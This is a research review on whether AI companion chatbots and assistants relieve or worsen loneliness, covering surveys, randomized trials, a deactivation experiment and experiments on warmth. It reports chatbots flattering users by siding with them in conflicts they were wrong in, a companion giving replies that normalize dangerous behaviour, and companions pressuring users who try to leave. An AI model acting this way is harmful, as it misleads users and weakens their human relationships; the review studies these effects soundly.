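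Fang and colleagues' best-known result is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But the study did not randomly assign how long people talked. Suppose a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He may talk to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night because he is miserable, and he will probably end the month lonelier than he began whether or not the chatbot does any harm. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' loneliness at the start, but that can't account for a breakup that happened later.

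Daily use was also only weakly correlated with loneliness. People whose daily use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness. The correlation with emotional dependence was stronger, at 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 5. "Heavy use" is relative here too, because the average was about five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

Loneliness fell slightly across the study as a whole, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for loneliness than not using it.

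### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measured momentary relief and others measured lasting change. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt within minutes of a conversation, while Li's team and Guingrich and Graziano measured general loneliness with the UCLA scale. In Li's trial, students felt better after talking to Sam, but at the end they were no less lonely than students who kept a journal. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves the symptom for a while without treating the cause.

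How much a chatbot appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. It looks best against 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, or a program that only converts units, and worse against talking to another student. Word games are a surprisingly demanding comparison because people liked them. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 62% of the word game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the chatbot group had kept chatting. If a daily word game improves people's mood a little, a chatbot could be useful and still do no better. The follow-up results are also some evidence that companions aren't unusually addictive, at least for people who didn't seek one out.

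The trials also recruited people with different opportunities to make friends. A first-year student lives among thousands of others who are looking for friends, so a random introduction may lead to a friendship. The same introduction might do little for a man of 50 who works from home and has little reason to meet his texting partner. He might benefit about as much from Sam as from a stranger, as the online workers in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

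Most participants also had not wanted a companion before researchers gave them one. In Fang and colleagues' study, 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who talks to Replika because a study pays for it may get less out of it than someone who downloaded it because they felt lonely. De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of Replika's reviews in an app store mention loneliness, and that 89% of those reviews are positive, compared with 64% of the others. But people who tried the app and felt no better may have deleted it without writing a review.

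Experiments that assign people a companion can't settle what happens to people who choose one and keep using it. To study that, researchers have followed existing users, as Zhang and colleagues did for about a year, or asked people to stop using AI. In the November 2026 trial *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than a control group.

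The age of the models doesn't explain the disappointing results so far, though it would be the most hopeful explanation. Participants talked to GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini or an earlier Replika, and a current model might remember more, pick up more cues and sound less formulaic. But GPT-3, the oldest, gave about as much momentary relief as GPT-4 did a year later, and GPT-4o mini produced no lasting benefit even with a memory and careful instructions. If Sam fell short because it couldn't become a friend down the hall, making it more fluent wouldn't fix that.

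### People who are severely or chronically lonely

None of these trials selected people for severe or long-term loneliness. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 2.2 on the scale from 1 to 4, and De Freitas and colleagues' usually started with scores in the thirties out of 100. Li's students were at risk because of a recent move, and many people in that position recover once they have settled in. A chatbot might help lonelier people more because they have more room to improve, or less if their loneliness depends on habits of thought that a friendly conversation doesn't change.

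Guingrich and Graziano looked separately at 31 chatbot users whom they classed as vulnerable because of signs such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems. These users were no more likely than the others to say that Replika had affected their social lives. That is mildly reassuring, but a group of 31 could reveal only a large difference, and the researchers compared users' own accounts of Replika's influence, not changes in their loneliness.

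Fang and colleagues found that the participants who were loneliest at the start tended to be less lonely by the end of the month. The researchers offer one explanation themselves, which is that people who score unusually high on any questionnaire tend to score closer to the average next time, partly because some of them were having a bad week. People who avoid their own emotions tended to end the month lonelier, as did those with a strong tendency to attach to others. The study had no group that went without AI, so we can't tell whether the chatbot contributed to any of these changes.

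Some small studies have looked at people who spend much of their time alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes one that followed 291 older adults living alone. Those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later, but they may have been healthier or more sociable to begin with. In a 12-week study, 50 older people with chronic pain who lived alone followed one of two conversation routines with a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with the more elaborate routine. Both groups used the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

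Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC News that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as older adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone. The experiments give this idea some indirect support, because using a chatbot clearly helped more than sitting alone, which may be the realistic alternative for someone who can't leave home. Nobody knows whether the relief would continue into a second year, or whether the person would stop calling a neighbor who used to visit.

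The evidence on chatbots is strongest for those that deliver therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review from July 2026, notes that randomized trials are more common for these chatbots, while much of the research on companions consists of interviews and surveys. A useful trial for chronic loneliness would recruit people who score high on the UCLA scale twice, several months apart, to exclude those who were only having a bad week. It would give some of them an AI companion, some regular calls from a person and some neither, and follow them for at least a year. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they had come to expect less rejection from other people, because loneliness could fall while they have the chatbot and return when it is gone.

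## Long-term users: surveys over months and a test of going without AI

Surveys that follow chatbot users for months suggest that loneliness leads people to seek company from AI, and that doing so may leave them slightly lonelier. Two randomized trials found that people who use AI see other people less. The known effects are mostly small, and neither trial tested what happens when people who rely on a companion have to give it up.

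### Which comes first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same people four times over a year to find out whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia.

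In each survey, people said how emotionally isolated they had felt over the previous four months and how often they had used a chatbot socially. Social use included asking for advice on a life decision as well as chatting for company. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey.

People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, four months later. People whose social use of chatbots had risen also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He advised against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be increasing both isolation and chatbot use.

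Folk and Dunn found the second effect with a single question about loneliness, but not with a broader measure of social connection. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. That may be right, but a broad measure is usually more reliable than the single question that showed harm. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory, so chance findings are more likely than in a test planned in advance.

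The researchers did check whether events such as breakups could have caused both changes. Hedrih reports that breakups tended to reduce people's sense of connection, but neither breakups nor other major events, such as moving or becoming a parent, were associated with more chatbot use afterward. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though slowly worsening depression still could. Only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys, and the others may have had different experiences.

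### Character.AI users with few friends

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the companion platform Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

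People who used the platform mainly for companionship had lower well-being than people who used it as intensively for other reasons. The difference was 0.48 points (interval 0.25 to 0.70) on a score that averages six answers, each from 1 to 7, about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. This is a noticeable gap, roughly a third of a standard deviation, but unhappy people may be more likely to look for companionship.

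More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, which is surprising if chatbots are harmful. However, the intensity questionnaire asks not only about time but also, for example, whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and happier people may be more likely to say yes.

Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. This might sound as if heavy use were especially bad for people seeking company, but the coefficients suggest something else. Among people with other motives, each additional point of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, the figure was:

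0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users who chatted a lot were about as well off as those who chatted less. The gap between companionship users and other users widened with heavier use because well-being was higher among intensive users with other motives. The widening was significant only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for chatting, not by their descriptions or chat histories.

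Companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots had lower well-being. This correlation is weak evidence that confiding in a chatbot harms them, because people who are already distressed have more to confide. The most personal conversations were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%).

If a chatbot can replace missing friends, using one for companionship should be linked to better well-being among people with few friends than among people with many. People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. But the link between companionship use and well-being did not change significantly with the size of a person's network (0.07 points, interval −0.14 to 0.28). The interval is consistent with a modest difference in either direction. A larger network was associated with much higher well-being, about half a point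 per standard deviation of network size.

The results for intensive use are easy to misread. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a news article from the university's AI institute, reports that intensive use among people with small networks was correlated with poor well-being. By the published coefficients, one standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.25 points more well-being among people with an average network. For networks one standard deviation smaller and larger than average, the figures are:

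smaller network: 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36

larger network: 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14

People with few friends had lower well-being overall, but among them, heavy chatbot users had higher well-being than light users. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The pattern is equally consistent with chatbots helping most when people have few friends.

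Some evidence from older people supports the more hopeful reading. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older adults who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties. Among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness fell. Neither result shows that AI reduced loneliness, since the users may have been healthier to begin with or may have recovered anyway.

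### The same platform a year later

Zhang and colleagues also followed Character.AI users over time. Of 1,182 people who completed a first survey, 439 completed a second about 12 months later, so 63% dropped out. Most of those who dropped out had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them.

The people who returned for the second survey had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, but the correction can't fully make up for missing people, such as contented heavy users who didn't take the second survey. Because the group changed, comparing average well-being between the two surveys would also be misleading.

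Intensive users tended to remain intensive users. Each standard deviation of intensity in the first survey predicted 0.42 standard deviations in the second. More intensive use in the second survey then went with slightly lower well-being, by 0.08 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.14), among people who had started with the same well-being and intensity. The path from early use through continued use to well-being was therefore:

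0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03 standard deviations

Apart from this path, how much people used Character.AI early on had no significant link to their well-being a year later. Their initial well-being was a far better predictor, with each standard deviation in the first survey predicting 0.75 standard deviations in the second.

The researchers then tested whether displacement, in which AI use takes the place of contact with people, could explain the link. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). The part of the link that ran through time with people was:

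−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

Lower contact did not explain another −0.06. Zhang and colleagues write that it "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being, but by these figures it accounts for between a quarter and a third. The results for companionship use and for confiding in chatbots are similar. Like the researchers in the Hong Kong telephone trial, Zhang and colleagues give too much weight to statistical significance. They emphasize that the unexplained part was not significant (p = 0.07), but it is more than twice as large as the part explained by lower contact. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, the unexplained part was larger (−0.11) and significant.

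Even the smaller share may not reflect displacement, because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, using one question about the past week. If a man reports seeing people for half an hour a day, the researchers can't tell whether he used to see them for three hours or has always seen them this little.

The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. A woman who became depressed that spring might stay at home, talk to Character.AI more and report low well-being, and the analysis would count her as evidence of displacement even though depression caused all three. The well-being score includes questions about support and belonging, so someone who sees few people might score lower almost by definition.

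Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use between their surveys to check whether their results depended on when they measured use. The link between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use in the first survey. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that a bad month both increases chatbot use and lowers well-being.

### Adding AI and taking it away

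Randomized trials give better evidence of displacement because researchers can change people's AI use and see whether their contact with others changes. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, describes the French trial in which chatbot users ended the month lonelier. The researchers asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. By the end, according to Osmonbekov, this group ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family than the control group.

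*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, listed real-life interactions as an outcome, so the researchers did not find this result by searching through their data. Fréget and colleagues also assigned the conversations at random, which makes their evidence on this point stronger than that of Fang and colleagues, whose heavier users chose how much to chat. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to AI might prolong rumination and leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out. If so, even a short conversation could displace an evening with friends.

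For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

The table shows the differences between the two-week group and the one-day group in standard deviations, adjusted for where each started.

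| Outcome | When | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | During the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness | Two weeks afterward | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | During the two weeks | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | During the two weeks | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with interactions | During the two weeks | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Time spent socializing | During the two weeks | +0.13 | 0.08 |
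| Time spent working | During the two weeks | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Emotional state | Two weeks afterward | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| General well-being | Two weeks afterward | +0.07 | 0.32 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly, either during the two weeks or afterward. The average difference in time spent socializing could be due to chance, but it grew significantly as the days went by. The drop in loneliness looks larger at the follow-up, but both estimates are imprecise, so the effect may not have grown.

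The result is surprising because most participants were not using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A fifth of participants had never used AI socially. The experiment is therefore better evidence about assistants than about companions, but it suggests that AI can displace people even when it isn't acting as a friend.

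Participants' comments suggest how this might happen. About 8% of those in the two-week group wrote that they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Practical requests like these may also lead to more personal conversation. Other participants mentioned having more free time or paying more attention to the people they were with. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

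Zhao and colleagues also examined whether people's social lives after one week helped explain their loneliness at the end. More time spent socializing seemed to account for a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and greater satisfaction with it for a reduction of 0.054. These estimates are better evidence than the Character.AI survey's because the researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI and measured social life before the final loneliness score. But they didn't assign participants to socialize more or enjoy it more, so another change, such as better sleep, could have affected both social life and loneliness.

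When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had been using ChatGPT for longer. Those who used it most each day did not benefit most, although they should have if AI displaces people mainly by taking up their time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. For example, asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague might save a user only two minutes, but after a year the user and the colleague may rarely talk.

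### Payment, dropout and expectations

Participants who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus if they complied, while those who gave it up for one day earned $5.71. The money might have made the first group happier or more willing to say the experiment had helped them. But either effect would probably also have raised their mood ratings, which hardly differed from the control group's.

The payments may have affected who finished. Before the final survey, 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If busy, sociable people in the one-day group decided more surveys weren't worth their time, those who remained would have been lonelier, and giving up AI would look better than it was. If the loneliest people left, the bias would go the other way. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences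 they had measured.

Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just made an effort to live without ChatGPT may want to believe it was worthwhile. The researchers had the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but giving it up for a day is much easier than for two weeks.

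The follow-up gives some reason to worry about such expectations. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records varied too much to rule out a real drop. Still, some people may have reported the change they thought they should have made, and they could have done the same when asked about loneliness.

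Some weaknesses in the study probably made the effect look smaller. In the two-week group, 19% of those who finished broke the rules at least once, and the main analysis included them. A lapse on a single day should matter little, but people who went back to ChatGPT for a week would have made the groups' results more similar.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other users, because the researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those most attached to it. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the study, and it is unlikely to have wanted a finding that people are less lonely without ChatGPT.

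### Why both explanations can be true

Loneliness can lead people to chatbots even if chatbots also displace friends. Suppose Martin feels forgotten after another week without a message from Ruth, so he starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. In the second week, a neighbor invites him to a quiz night, but he is comfortable at home talking to the companion, so he doesn't go and misses a chance to make friends.

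If loneliness only drives people to chatbots, taking the chatbot away should not make Martin less lonely, but if the chatbot displaces people, he should start to see more of them. The deactivation experiment supports the second prediction for ordinary ChatGPT users, and the French trial supports it from the other direction. Neither result contradicts the first explanation, and Folk and Dunn found that isolation predicted later chatbot use on both of their measures.

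A loop made of two weak effects is itself weak. For illustration, suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness increases chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that the same rise in chatbot use increases loneliness by 0.1 four months after that. The loneliness that comes back around after eight months is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations

This could add up over years, particularly for people whose habits rarely change, but it is too slow to turn a mildly lonely person into a severely lonely one within a year. A few people could still be affected much worse than average.

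The benefit of giving up AI is also small. On the full UCLA scale, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations is less than one point. In Lasgaard and colleagues' large meta-analysis, social support interventions reduced loneliness about three times as much. A lonely person would probably gain more from a weekly call than from deleting ChatGPT. Such small effects give an individual user little reason for alarm, though they can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

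These averages may not apply to people who depend on a companion. In the deactivation experiment, people who lost AI could ask a colleague or relative instead. Someone with no one to ask might lose a source of comfort with nothing to replace it. A better test would randomly assign regular users of companion apps to stop for several weeks, then compare the effects on those who have friends nearby and those who have few other people to talk to, for example because they can't leave home.

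## Experiments on flattery, warmth and appeals to stay

To learn which chatbot behaviors help or harm people, researchers have varied one behavior at a time, because studies that take AI away from people can't separate the effects of each behavior. They found that constant agreement from a chatbot makes people less willing to repair a quarrel than criticism does, and that a friend-like manner makes people more attached to the chatbot but not less lonely. Appeals to stay keep people talking a little longer after they say goodbye. None of these experiments recruited people because they were lonely, so applying the results to loneliness is partly inference.

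### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. These tests date from 2025, so newer models may agree less.

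They then asked 800 American adults to recall a conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

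People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also 0.49 points less willing (interval 0.22 to 0.75) to apologize, make things better or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

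The weakness of these experiments is that the comparison chatbot condemned the user. Part of the half-point gap may come from condemnation making people more willing to apologize, rather than agreement making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They add that people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement, so a chatbot that avoids judging may still seem to take the user's side.

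One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied the tone of the reply, giving some people a warm, informal version and others a machine-like one with the same content. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A companion might therefore be able to stay friendly while disagreeing.

The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view. This may be why they discouraged repair, although the researchers did not vary it separately. Users still rated the agreeing replies as better and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. They were equally likely to describe the agreeing and disapproving chatbots as objective, so they may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. Developers can reduce the problem. Stanford University (2026) reports that even telling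 a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot actively affirmed the user's views, while a second AI step removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies before the user saw them. Both chatbots used GPT-4o and followed the same instructions on tone.

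In one experiment, 592 American adults each described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. After one conversation with a chatbot, they predicted how discussing the problem with that person would go. Those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). If they act on that feeling, they may never discuss the problem with the person they named.

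In a longer, three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because agreement could do the most harm there.

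People assigned the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those assigned the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale (about 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend significantly less time with others. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice was also 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale.

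The finding about effort comes from the single conversation, although the paper's title could suggest that human company came to feel more effortful over the three weeks. It concerns how much effort people expected, and nobody recorded how hard the later conversation with the friend actually was. The drop in satisfaction comes from the longer trial, but only in comparison with the neutral chatbot. People without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether three weeks of flattery leaves people less satisfied than using no AI at all.

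Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to matching people's friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for this share of the difference in satisfaction:

0.079 / 0.19 ≈ 41%

This fits the idea that a companion can raise what users expect of their friends. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which collects teenagers' accounts of relying on chatbots, wrote that getting most of what they wanted from AI "has made it harder for real people to meet my expectations". But the 41% is uncertain. People who are unhappy with their friends will probably also say their friends understand them less, so the gap may partly measure the dissatisfaction it is supposed to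 explain.

In a final experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. A majority (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose their chatbot's style is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

### If the user expects rejection

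These findings suggest a danger for someone like Martin, who reads Ruth's silence as proof that she doesn't care. CBT would have him test that belief, but a chatbot that agrees with him can seem like independent evidence for it. If the chatbot also leaves out Ruth's point of view, as the agreeing replies in Cheng's experiments tended to, it won't prompt him to consider that she might be working late. This is an inference, since no experiment described here measured whether agreement makes lonely people expect more rejection.

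Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that a sycophantic chatbot might lower satisfaction by turning users against the people they had complained about, but their experiment with 1,099 people produced evidence against this. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The average user may not think worse of a friend just because a chatbot agrees with one complaint. Someone who already expects rejection and complains every evening might, but that hasn't been tested.

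The evidence applies better to what happens next in Martin's story. When Ruth finally apologizes, he coldly tells her that he is busy anyway. If he then asks a chatbot whether he was wrong, his position is much like that of the participants who discussed a conflict of their own. He would probably be less willing to write to her again if the chatbot called his reply a healthy boundary than if it criticized the reply.

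Harsh disagreement is also risky. Lonely people tend to think poorly of themselves and others, so a chatbot that called Martin's behavior unacceptable might persuade him that Ruth is better off without him. Cheng's disapproving chatbot made people more willing to apologize than the agreeing one did, but the researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether people with weaker social ties were more susceptible, and found no sign of this in the trial's main outcomes, such as where people preferred to seek advice. This is only limited reassurance about lonely users, because those outcomes did not include satisfaction with other people, and someone with many acquaintances can still be lonely.

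A commercial companion may be especially unlikely to object. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had an AI model play nine users with problems such as depression or an eating disorder, and recorded 1,674 exchanges with Replika. Curiosity or caring was the main emotion in about 60% of Replika's replies, while disapproval was nearly absent. The researchers judged 15.2% of the replies harmful, often because they echoed or normalized something dangerous. The rate in everyday use should be lower, because the researchers steered the conversations toward risky subjects, but the audit shows that a companion can be sympathetic and still fail to disagree when the user needs it to.

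### Turning friendliness up and down

Besides agreeing with the user, a chatbot can be likable by joking, talking about its own feelings, claiming experiences it never had, or showing an interest in becoming closer to the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this relationship-seeking manner at five strengths in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

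Their method changes a model's internal activity instead of its written instructions. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one detached, to find a list of numbers that pushes the model toward the first kind when added to its activations. This list is the steering vector. They multiplied it by a chosen strength, λ (lambda), before adding it:

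new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, Llama-3.1-70B behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it was strongly relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1, which in effect subtracted the vector, it was cold and formal. Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but a user can undo them by asking it to act more like a tool. In tests, such requests changed the steered model's behavior very little.

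In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults joined a four-week trial in which they talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned the strength, the subject (personal matters or government policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to separate liking from wanting. A smoker may crave cigarettes long after he stops enjoying them. To measure liking, they asked participants to rate each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions any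 more helpful than the cold ones.

The study measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they were that their conversations were over. Users of the relationship-seeking versions rated their sadness 6 points higher, and the difference grew during the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, but they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may partly reflect ordinary regret that something was ending.

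Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on this scale. A developer who makes such a model somewhat friendlier should therefore expect users to become more attached to it.

After the last session of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Roughly 28% did so after a single session, according to the odds ratio of 2.02 that Kirk and colleagues report. They describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but it was the odds that doubled, not the probability. The increase is still substantial, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month or the single session.

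For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also personal. These people were not clinically addicted. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and who was sadder in the final week would fit the pattern.

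None of this made people less lonely. The researchers combined answers about loneliness and social connection into one score, and users of the relationship-seeking and cold versions differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Depression, anxiety and general well-being did not differ either. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects, which smaller trials of companions could not do. But everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it tested the effect of the chatbot's manner and can't show whether having one helps.

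People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so discussing policy may have helped a little and discussing personal matters may have had no effect. After the ChatGPT and French trials, this is a third reason to doubt that a daily personal conversation with a chatbot is good for the average person.

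Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them. Its memory made it seem slightly more like a friend, but did not make it more likable or improve their well-being. Users found the relationship-seeking versions more personalized even when those versions had no memory.

These averages come from a cross-section of British adults. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that a relational style of conversational AI appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. If the same is true of lonely adults, the people most drawn to a friend-like chatbot may differ from those in the trial.

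### Where warmth and validation help

Warmth has benefits, at least for a while. In De Freitas's earlier experiments, the friendly chatbot Jessie relieved loneliness more than an unemotional assistant did. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones just after a conversation, though the benefit faded over the month. Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot also made people feel more cared for and understood than the neutral one did.

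For someone in despair, even a brief improvement could matter a great deal. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 volunteered that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so these students may have recovered for other reasons. Developers should still take such accounts seriously before making a companion colder. Coldness can also hurt users. In Kirk's trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

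A chatbot can validate a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it. For example, it can acknowledge that three days of silence hurts without agreeing that Ruth has stopped caring. The experiment on tone suggests that a warm reply doesn't necessarily make people more convinced that they are right, but no trial described here tested whether a warm chatbot that questions gloomy beliefs reduces loneliness.

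A companion that is warm without flattering may be difficult to build, because warmth and flattery tend to increase together. When Kirk and colleagues raised the setting of their relationship-seeking steering vector from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the attachment they attribute to a relationship-seeking manner may therefore come from the model agreeing with users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar evidence that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic.

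### When the user says goodbye

Some companions also pressure users who try to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, because they "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common these patterns are and what effects they have.

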